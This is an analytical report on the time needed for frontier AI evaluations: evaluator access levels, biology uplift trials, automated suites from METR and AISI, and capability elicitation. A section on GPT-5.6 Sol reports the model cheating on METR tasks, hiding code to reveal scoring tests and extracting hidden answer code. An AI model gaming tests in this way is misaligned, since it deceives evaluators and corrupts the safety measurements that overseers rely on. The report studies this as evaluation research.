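They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or releases that depend on the test results. They believe companies could already offer AL2, because existing technical and legal safeguards would probably deal with the security risks.

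The levels differ much less in time than in access. Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more than 20 under AL3. Charnock and colleagues present AL1 as the Code's "best practice", which the Code defines as the methods developers themselves accept as best. But most of the evaluators in the table had two weeks or less, so even the lowest level provides more time than developers usually seem to give. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from public information and that companies may in fact provide different access.

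They also write that no frontier company appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. This seems to conflict with the six-month campaign on GPT-4, unless they don't count its red-teamers as evaluators or mean only recent practice.

Under their proposal, a developer with four minor updates a year would need to arrange about sixteen weeks of outside testing for them, whereas Sacks thinks the government should leave such updates out of its review. The Code is more lenient than the proposal, since it doesn't require an outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process.

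## The view that human uplift trials need their own schedule

Active Site's human uplift trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, twice as long as the four weeks that Charnock and colleagues want for outside evaluators. Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and one of the trial's senior authors, makes METR's case for a separate schedule. He writes that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it.

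### From task design to published result

Righetti says the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. That time covers designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval, recruiting participants and running the study, but he doesn't say how long each stage took.

The tasks have to be safe for beginners, resemble something an attacker would need to do, and be hard enough that few people manage them without AI. The task in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot at Los Alamos, turned out not to meet the last condition. Volunteers had to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, and most of the group without AI eventually succeeded, though staff helped those who got stuck. The paper says that finding a task both realistic and hard enough would take "an immense investment" in trial runs.

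Active Site had the opposite problem. Its three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into a ring called a plasmid (molecular cloning), and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Using simulations based on a pilot, the researchers expected 58.5% of participants without AI to succeed at cloning, but only about 18% did. The researchers suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more laboratory time, and either would make a trial longer.

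A biosafety committee had to approve the materials, and an ethics board had to approve the treatment of participants and changes to the plan. On the second day, for example, the researchers lowered the pipetting standard that participants had to meet before moving on, because so few had met it.

Active Site advertised for participants at universities around Boston, on social media and at community events. It wanted adults who could attend throughout and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It aimed for 160 people and got 153, of whom 81% were undergraduates. Summer was probably convenient for students, and a trial that had to start in October might have trouble recruiting as many people.

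Randomisation was quick by comparison. After the participants had completed safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, an independent statistician's program assigned 76 of them to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

The laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August, in 39 four-hour sessions. That is 156 hours, or about four ordinary working weeks, but the trial couldn't easily have been that short. Cells need time to grow between steps. Half the participants came in the morning and half in the afternoon, so full-day sessions would have needed about twice the space.

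*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is dated 18 February 2026, just under six months after the last session. A developer might get the main result sooner, because the researchers wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group. They presumably spent some of the six months writing the paper and asking an advisory board whether it was safe to publish.

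### What Active Site found

Participants got a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to work out which methods to use and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The internet group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, but software blocked AI tools. The AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

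The table shows the share of each group that completed each task, as reported by Active Site.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row was the primary endpoint, the result the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the whole sequence, so there was no sign that AI helped. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, although cell culture came close, and the AI group finished it about six days earlier. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on all but one.

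They also used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks, and estimated that someone with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as someone without it. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI may have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances. This result makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than the primary endpoint because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks.

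Many experts had expected AI to raise success rates. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts. A benchmark score might not have narrowed the disagreement, since part of it was about how much novices could do in a laboratory at all.

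The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti says this is in the same range as two well-known sets of biology test questions, which he says cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He thinks good staff are harder to find than money, especially people who can run such a study's operations.

Four frontier models came out during the trial. Active Site gave the AI group access to two of them, GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five sessions.

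### Why a trial can't simply use fewer people

Recruiting 40 people instead of 153 would save time, but the trial would be too small to confidently rule out luck, even if AI appeared to quadruple the success rate. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it. In two groups of 20, we would expect one success without AI and four with it. But if AI made no difference and five of the 40 people succeeded anyway, four or more of them would still be in the AI group about one time in six.

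Researchers therefore choose two error rates before they decide how many people to recruit. With a two-sided 5% test, they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. With 80% power, they have a four in five chance of detecting a difference of the size they are looking for. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

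*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 20%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2075 ÷ 0.0225, or about 72 people per group. A slightly more careful formula gives 75. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the answer is about 430 per group, or 860 people in total.

The second trial needs many more people because the difference is a third as large and the formula divides by the square of the difference, which alone would multiply the number by nine. Success rates near zero vary a little less from one group to the next, so the increase is about sixfold.

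Active Site also calculated that it needed about 75 people per group, but from different assumptions. It expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, wanted 90% power and tested only for an improvement. So few people succeeded that the trial was much less sensitive than planned. The researchers later calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

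Researchers could also choose an easier outcome. Detecting a 1.4-fold improvement takes about 90 people per group when the rise is from 50% to 70%, but about 2,200 when it is from 5% to 7%. Active Site therefore learned more from the single steps than from the full sequence. However, somebody who completes half the steps hasn't made a virus, so an easier outcome is a less direct measure of the danger.

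The smaller the effect that would change a decision, the more people a trial needs. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Detecting a fivefold rise from 5% to 25% would take only about 50 people per group. A trial the size of Active Site's could therefore detect a large change but miss a smaller one that matters.

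### Faster studies and what they give up

Researchers can save time by testing people at a computer instead of in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered.

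A study like this needs no laboratory, biosafety committee or cell cultures. Collecting the written answers still took two months, largely because ten people each had many tasks to work through. A larger group could probably have finished in a few weeks.

Computer-based trials don't test practical laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial found a much larger effect than Active Site's laboratory trial, though both tested models from about the same period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The two trials used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who had only the computer-based result might well have overestimated what novices could do in the laboratory.

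These tasks also may not have needed human participants. On most of the question sets, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using AI. The main exception was a set of short-answer questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A developer that wants a cautious estimate could often get one more quickly by testing the model itself.

The Los Alamos pilot still tested people in a laboratory, but it had only ten participants and a task that took about three days. Three of the five people with AI completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had completed the task.

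*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that statistical significance is the wrong goal for such studies, and that watching how people and AI work together is more useful. In early runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Ten people are enough to discover a problem like this. But a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards also has to know how often people succeed despite such problems, which has to be measured statistically.

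Developers' own trials are the easiest to fit around a release and can use the model about to launch. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several by Anthropic, including one with 30 experts and a laboratory study with eight people, neither of which found clear evidence of uplift. In another, Anthropic reported that participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. These trials can influence decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's findings on planning how to acquire a biological weapon contributed to its stricter safeguards for Opus 4.

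Outsiders often learn too little about human uplift trials to judge them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) contacted 53 people and interviewed 16 who had run or were running such studies. One complained that the reports published with new models may not even make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews may leave out developers' reasons for keeping these details private.

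### A trial every six months

Righetti proposes that developers keep using quick tests for each model while researchers run large trials separately, about every six months at first and perhaps more often later. That way, not every release would have to wait for a trial, and the trials would show whether the quick tests are still a good guide to what people can do. When decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants and observe them as new models come out.

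This resembles OpenAI's plan to check its automated tests against periodic "deeper dives". The Los Alamos researchers similarly suggest using a few large trials to design tests that software can run, because they consider a study like theirs impractical for every release. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models refuse dangerous biology requests, also says uplift studies are too slow and expensive to replace tests of the model itself.

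Suppose a model scores 60% on a biology suite in January, and 5% of novices using it in a trial complete the core tasks. In July a new model scores 80%, and 20% of novices succeed in a second trial. Developers would learn that a higher score now means much more help for a beginner, and they could make the suite's danger threshold stricter. But if only 8% succeeded in the second trial, the trial would be far too small to show whether anything had changed. Two trials a year could reveal that the quick tests had missed a large jump, but they would be a poor check on small changes in the scores.

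A six-month schedule is also ambitious. Active Site spent eight weeks in the laboratory and took almost six more months to publish, so a second trial on this schedule would begin before the first trial's results were published. Righetti thinks researchers can work faster now that they know how to run such a study. They could probably share early results with developers before the full paper was ready, or let the trials overlap, which would require more skilled staff, who he thinks are scarce.

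Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. He estimates that recent filters for dangerous biology and chemistry questions took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company started only after an alarming result, it would have to delay its next model or leave the current one unprotected. Starting early could also reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions that the filters block. However, some of this work may turn out to have been unnecessary, or at least premature.

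### When a developer can't take a model back

The proposal assumes a release is reversible. If a trial shows in March that a model released in January is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its filters or restrict who may use it. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He excludes cases where the stakes are too high, the wait for the next trial is too long, or the developer can't undo the release.

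Open-weight models are the clearest case of a release that a developer can't undo. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. If a trial later shows that the model helps people make weapons, the developer can withdraw the download but can't delete the copies people already have. Users can also remove the safeguards, so building better ones before release doesn't solve the problem.

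For an open model, the evidence has to come before the release. The developer could run a trial on the unreleased model, which might delay the release by months. It could instead rely on an earlier trial of a closed model with similar abilities, as long as open models remain somewhat behind the best closed ones. This would be much quicker, but someone could still fine-tune the open model for biology and make it more useful than the one in the trial.

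Even a closed model's release is only partly reversible. A developer can stop the model from answering questions about growing viruses, but can't make people forget the answers they already have. The argument therefore works better for a risk that builds up over years, as people learn to use a model, than for one where a single good answer could be enough to cause harm.

### Old models and inexperienced users

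Active Site published its results two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, but most of the models its participants used dated from the middle of 2025 or earlier. A separate schedule wouldn't prevent this lag, since the results would still arrive after newer models had launched. A finding of large uplift would remain useful, because later models are unlikely to help less. A finding of little uplift might not hold for a stronger model, so a developer would need other evidence to apply it to one.

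The model can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, with no way to get the earlier version back. If that happened during a three-month study, some of the results would come from a different model. Developers could avoid this by keeping a fixed version available, but participants would miss improvements that real users get. Active Site chose to add new models, so its results describe what was available over one summer and can't be attributed to any single model.

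There seem to be no published laboratory results with models released in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 novices used one of two open-weight models, Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3. The trial covered only planning, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant, though with so few people only a very large difference could have been significant. The report describes wet-laboratory trials as still at an early stage.

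Reflection aims to avoid adding risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already pose, so a comparison with Kimi K3 makes sense. However, that comparison can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. If every developer compares its model with the last one, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single trial raising concern. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

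Another objection is that novices may use the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photo of sick-looking cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use AI well. One interviewed researcher thought even six months of practice could be enough for a complete novice to succeed instead of failing.

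The evidence for this is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The models also made mistakes that practice might not have fixed, such as giving wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. And some things were easier for participants than they would be for an attacker, since participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy their own materials. So it is unclear whether the trial underestimated or overestimated the danger. Righetti makes the same point about such trials in general and wants future ones to investigate it. A future trial could add a third group with several weeks of AI training, but it would have to recruit about 75 more people and start later.

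### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree knows what to ask and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so a model may become dangerous in their hands well before it can guide a beginner. If developers wait until novices succeed, the warning may come too late. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science.

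*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives this some support, suggesting that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, while specialists in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed than new abilities. But there are far more novices than trained biologists, so even a small improvement in novices' abilities could add more potential attackers. Both groups seem worth studying, and a result for one doesn't settle the question for the other.

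Righetti agrees that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, but he expects them to be substantially harder. Teams of experts are hard to recruit, success is harder to define when the task is original research, and the work needs closer oversight because it could produce dangerous knowledge. Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do, so two small groups might be unequal from the start.

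Researchers could deal with this last problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. They would then compare each expert's two results, so the trial would need fewer people. But each expert would have to work longer, and the researchers would have to design two equally difficult tasks.

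## How long automated test suites take

An automated suite needs no participants, so it can produce results much faster than a human uplift trial. Someone has to build the suite first, but once it exists, it can run a new model through hundreds of tasks in about a day if nothing breaks. People then have to check what happened, which usually takes longer than the run.

### What happens during a run

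METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR runs its suite of software tasks. Staff first connect to the new model and find out how it behaves. If the model is unreleased, they also have to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the connection. They then try it on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold.

For the main run, software starts six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. In each attempt, the model gets its own copy of the task, such as a folder of code with a fault in it. It works until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. A program then scores the result, for example by checking whether the repaired code works.

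METR says the 1,000 attempts should take about a day in theory, but staff often have to restart because the software that runs them breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff look for others by hand, and several reviewers decide the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, about as long as many of the access windows evaluators have reported.

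### The arithmetic of a run

Take an invented suite of 200 tasks with six attempts at each, or 1,200 attempts. If an attempt lasts four hours on average and the evaluator can run 300 at once, the machine time is

(200 × 6 × 4) ÷ 300 = 16 hours

But if one task takes 24 hours, the run takes at least a day, because the model has to do that task's steps in order. Doubling the capacity to 600 attempts at once would halve the 16 hours to eight, but the evaluator would still wait a day. If a server fails 20 hours into the long task and the attempt has to start again, the wait becomes 44 hours.

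Then somebody has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did. At ten minutes each, 1,200 transcripts take 200 hours, a working week for five people. Reading a random tenth would take 20 hours, but if the model had cheated in five of the attempts, the reader would have about a 59% chance of missing all five. That could matter a lot if those five were its only successes on the hardest tasks.

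### An hour for 500 coding tasks

One of the fastest reported times comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which ran SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes on a single large machine. The benchmark has 500 tasks in which a model fixes real software bugs. Running it is much like running a suite of hacking exercises, though it doesn't test for a dangerous capability.

Another team, All Hands, originally needed "several days" for 300 similar tasks and cut this to several hours by using 32 machines. Epoch AI saved time partly by building the software environment for each task in advance and storing it compactly. Building the environments on the first run may take up to several hours and about 280 GB of storage, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

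Epoch AI could also send requests to the models very quickly. Each run used 100 to 150 million tokens, or roughly two million a minute, and Epoch AI says nobody could match its times without high rate limits, which are caps on how much a customer can send in a given period. If each attempt in the invented suite used 10 million tokens, the whole suite would use 12 billion. At two million a minute, that would take 100 hours, even though the evaluator's machines could do the work in 16 hours. An outside evaluator testing an unreleased model would depend on the developer to raise the limit.

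An hour is probably a poor guide to how long newer suites take. When OpenAI helped build the benchmark, professional developers judged that 196 of the 500 tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Epoch AI allowed just 300,000 tokens per task, and the models it timed date from early 2025 or before. In February 2026 it overhauled the scaffold, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It then had to retest key models because their old scores were no longer comparable.

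### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI has built a much longer test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten.

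Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, more than 300 times what Epoch AI allowed for a coding task. AISI gives this limit in tokens, not hours, but we can roughly estimate the time. If a model processes 100,000 tokens a minute, including earlier text that it rereads at each step, it would use 10 million tokens in under two hours and 100 million in almost 17 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* mentions a software-building test on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens, which would take about a week at the same speed.

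The ten attempts can run in parallel, but each one has to be long. No model that AISI tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed. AISI saved some work by giving several older models only five attempts at the full budget, which made those results less certain. A model with a 30% chance of finishing would fail all five attempts about 17% of the time, compared with 3% for ten attempts.

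A smaller token budget would shorten the run, but the test might miss a capability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. If going from 10 to 20 million tokens gained five percentage points, the next five would take another 20 million tokens and the five after that another 40 million, so each gain would take about twice as long as the last.

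Money seems to be less of an obstacle on these tasks. At the 50 million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. At the average cost, that would be about $3,550 per model.

Longer runs are not always worth the wait. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual token budget on one coding benchmark, from about 16 million to 30 million, and scores rose by only 0.3 percentage points. An evaluator who knew this beforehand could stop early, but finding out generally takes at least one long run. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which could save a lot of time if the predictions are reliable.

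Faults are also more likely to interrupt longer attempts. If there is a 1% chance each hour that a fault ends the session, faults will end about 16% of 17-hour attempts. McFadyen and colleagues had to rerun any attempt in which the model took more than 90 minutes to produce a single response.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR reports its results as a time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first works out how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half, so a model with a horizon of ten hours would succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

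In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

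The time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

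Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could make the model look too weak, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it hasn't shown. When METR left these attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

More computing power wouldn't solve this, because further attempts at the same flawed tasks would probably produce more cheating. Staff have to repair the tasks and run them again, or decide case by case what the model did. Suppose the automatic checks flag 240 of the 1,200 attempts in the invented suite, and two reviewers each spend half an hour on every one. The review would take 240 hours of staff time, more than it took to read all the transcripts once.

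Reviewers also need to know the tasks well to recognize cheating. A model that finds a password in a forgotten file has probably cheated if its task was to repair a program, but in a hacking exercise it may have done what a real attacker would do. Clearer instructions could settle some of these cases in advance, and METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often models cheat, but better instructions take time to write.

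### Building and replacing a suite

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks and removed or revised about two in five of the original ones (15 removed, 53 revised). METR generally removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, a model could easily cheat on it, or the scoring program had errors. It also checked the quality of the new tasks before adding them.

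Measuring how long a task takes people can also be slow. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The expanded suite has 31 tasks that METR thinks would take a person eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of them and uses estimates for the other 26.

Timing three people on each of those 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. METR could hire many people at once, but it would still have to wait two and a half working weeks for the first result on a task that takes a person 100 hours. Estimating the times is much quicker but makes the results on the longest tasks less reliable. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which helps explain why it didn't trust a horizon of 71 or 270 hours.

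AISI has a similar problem with its shorter hacking tasks. According to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI has timed experts on just over a third of them, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

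Evaluators call a test suite saturated when models can complete nearly all of its tasks. A saturated suite still takes as long to run, but evaluators learn little from it. A suite can become saturated soon after an update. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the suite it had expanded in January as nearly saturated.

METR published its next major update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The first version came out in March 2025, so the versions have come about ten months apart. METR also does other work, so these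 gaps don't show how long the tasks took to build. But the January suite was nearly saturated within weeks, and evaluators then waited about nine months for the next one.

When METR changes its tasks, it also has to retest earlier models to see the trend. After the January update, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mainly because of the changed tasks and random variation between runs. METR retested only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

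AISI is now building simulated networks with active defenders, because it expects undefended ones to become too easy. Shared software can speed up some of this work. AISI released a standard toolkit, *Inspect Cyber*, because teams often rewrite a lot of set-up code for each new set of hacking tests. The toolkit doesn't make it faster to find out how long a task takes an expert.

### What AI can take over

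Evaluators already use AI for parts of this work. METR's automatic checks narrow down the transcripts that people need to review most closely. McFadyen and colleagues used one language model to grade answers to questions about medicine and general expert knowledge, and another to stop attempts in which the tested model kept submitting the same answer.

A model can also help repair its own tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did at Anthropic. This could save a lot of time, since software failures are one of the main reasons a run planned for one day takes longer. If the model finds in an hour a fault that would have taken an engineer two days, an evaluator with only a week of access saves nearly two days of it.

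A repair could change the scores without anyone noticing, for instance by making the scoring program accept wrong answers. An evaluator could check for this by running an older model before and after the repair and comparing its scores. METR did something similar when it moved its suite to different software. It compared five models on the old and new systems, and two scored significantly higher on the old one. This check requires another run, but it could use a small part of the suite, and the evaluator could do it before getting access to the new model.

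AI seems much less useful for designing new tests. For its November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. The result comes from one organisation and may not hold for later models, but for now evaluators who need to replace a saturated suite probably still have to design the new tasks themselves.

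## How long capability elicitation takes

After running a suite, evaluators can often raise the model's score by using the model differently. The simplest changes take an afternoon, but building a new scaffold or fine-tuning the model could easily take weeks. There is no agreed point at which evaluators have done enough.

A model's first score on a capability test is a lower bound on what it can do. If it solves 30 of 100 hacking exercises without cheating, it might solve ten more with clearer instructions or a better tool.

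Evaluators rarely report how many working days they spent on elicitation, and no one seems to have published a curve showing how a model's score changes with staff time. Good curves exist for score against compute, which is much easier to count.

### Prompts and repeated attempts

Changing the prompt is usually quickest, since an evaluator can rewrite the instructions and try them on a few tasks the same day. METR's example guidelines for elicitation (2024) describe models that give up with most of their budget left, wait for approval from a person who isn't there, or submit an answer without checking it. METR calls such failures "spurious", because a small change can fix them and they reveal little about the model's underlying ability.

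Making more attempts needs even less skill, though it uses more machine time. Suppose a model breaks into a test server in 2% of its attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% in ten attempts (1 − 0.98^10) and 87% in a hundred (1 − 0.98^100). If the attempts can all run at once, a hundred may take little longer than ten.

A better prompt can replace many of the repeated attempts. If an afternoon's work on the instructions raised the success rate to 10%, about 20 attempts would be as likely to produce a success as the hundred. If the model misreads the instructions in the same way every time, a better prompt may be the only thing that helps.

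Repeated attempts are also more useful to someone who can tell which one worked. A hacker knows at once whether they have got in, whereas someone with ten protocols for growing a virus might have to try each one in a laboratory. McFadyen and colleagues let six models resubmit their answers, and either told them whether each answer was right or only confirmed that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether they were right, and by 9.3 points when they were not.

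Even the smaller gain may be an overestimate. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

### More computing per attempt

To give a model more compute, an evaluator may only have to raise the token limit and wait for a longer run. The table shows the gain from a larger token budget in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, next to the gain from letting models resubmit. Both gains are averages across the six models, in percentage points, except that the larger budget's gain on HealthBench is in the benchmark's own points.

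| Benchmark | Typical limit → tested limit (tokens) | Gain from larger limit | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
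| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. They also vary so much between benchmarks that an evaluator can't assume a method that worked on mathematics will work on medicine.

Performance on hacking tasks seems especially sensitive to the token limit. AISI estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on its hacking tasks, meaning the length of task they succeed at 80% of the time. The horizon was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million, so testing only at the lower limit would have badly underestimated these models.

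A low token limit affects the longest tasks first. AISI finds that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. Limits that were adequate for older models can therefore be too low for newer ones that can keep going. AISI and Irregular, which also tests models' cyber capabilities, found that extra budget rarely made a difference until recently. But AISI reports that the newest models they tested, from November 2025, could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

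METR (2026) similarly points out that a score at one fixed level of spending is less useful when scores keep rising as spending reaches high levels. On METR's software tasks, however, more tokens have sometimes made little difference. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, 32 million tokens per attempt, but reported that its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million.

### Tools and scaffolds

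Scaffolds take more staff time because somebody has to write the software, watch the model use it and fix what goes wrong. An older experiment by METR (2024) gives some idea of the gains. METR tested a series of agents (models combined with scaffolds) on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small website or repairing a server.

Before OpenAI's post-training, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30% with a similar simple scaffold. METR then added more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

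METR's scaffolds roughly followed its own progress over the previous year, so those eight points are about what a year of development added. Part of the work was training the second model on 8,947 human ratings. If each rating took 30 seconds, the ratings alone would have taken one person nearly two working weeks.

The experiment suggests that OpenAI's post-training mattered much more than anything METR did afterwards. But METR spent only "a day or two of effort" on prompts for the raw model, and thought more work would probably have raised that model's score. METR also didn't have full access to GPT-4, so a developer or a thief with a copy of the model might have improved its performance more.

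A poor choice of scaffold can also lower the score. The same model scored noticeably lower with two public scaffolds than with METR's simplest one.

More recently, METR (2026) checked whether its own scaffolds drew out much less capability than the ones developers build for their customers. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex, and compared their time horizons with earlier results from its own scaffolds. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

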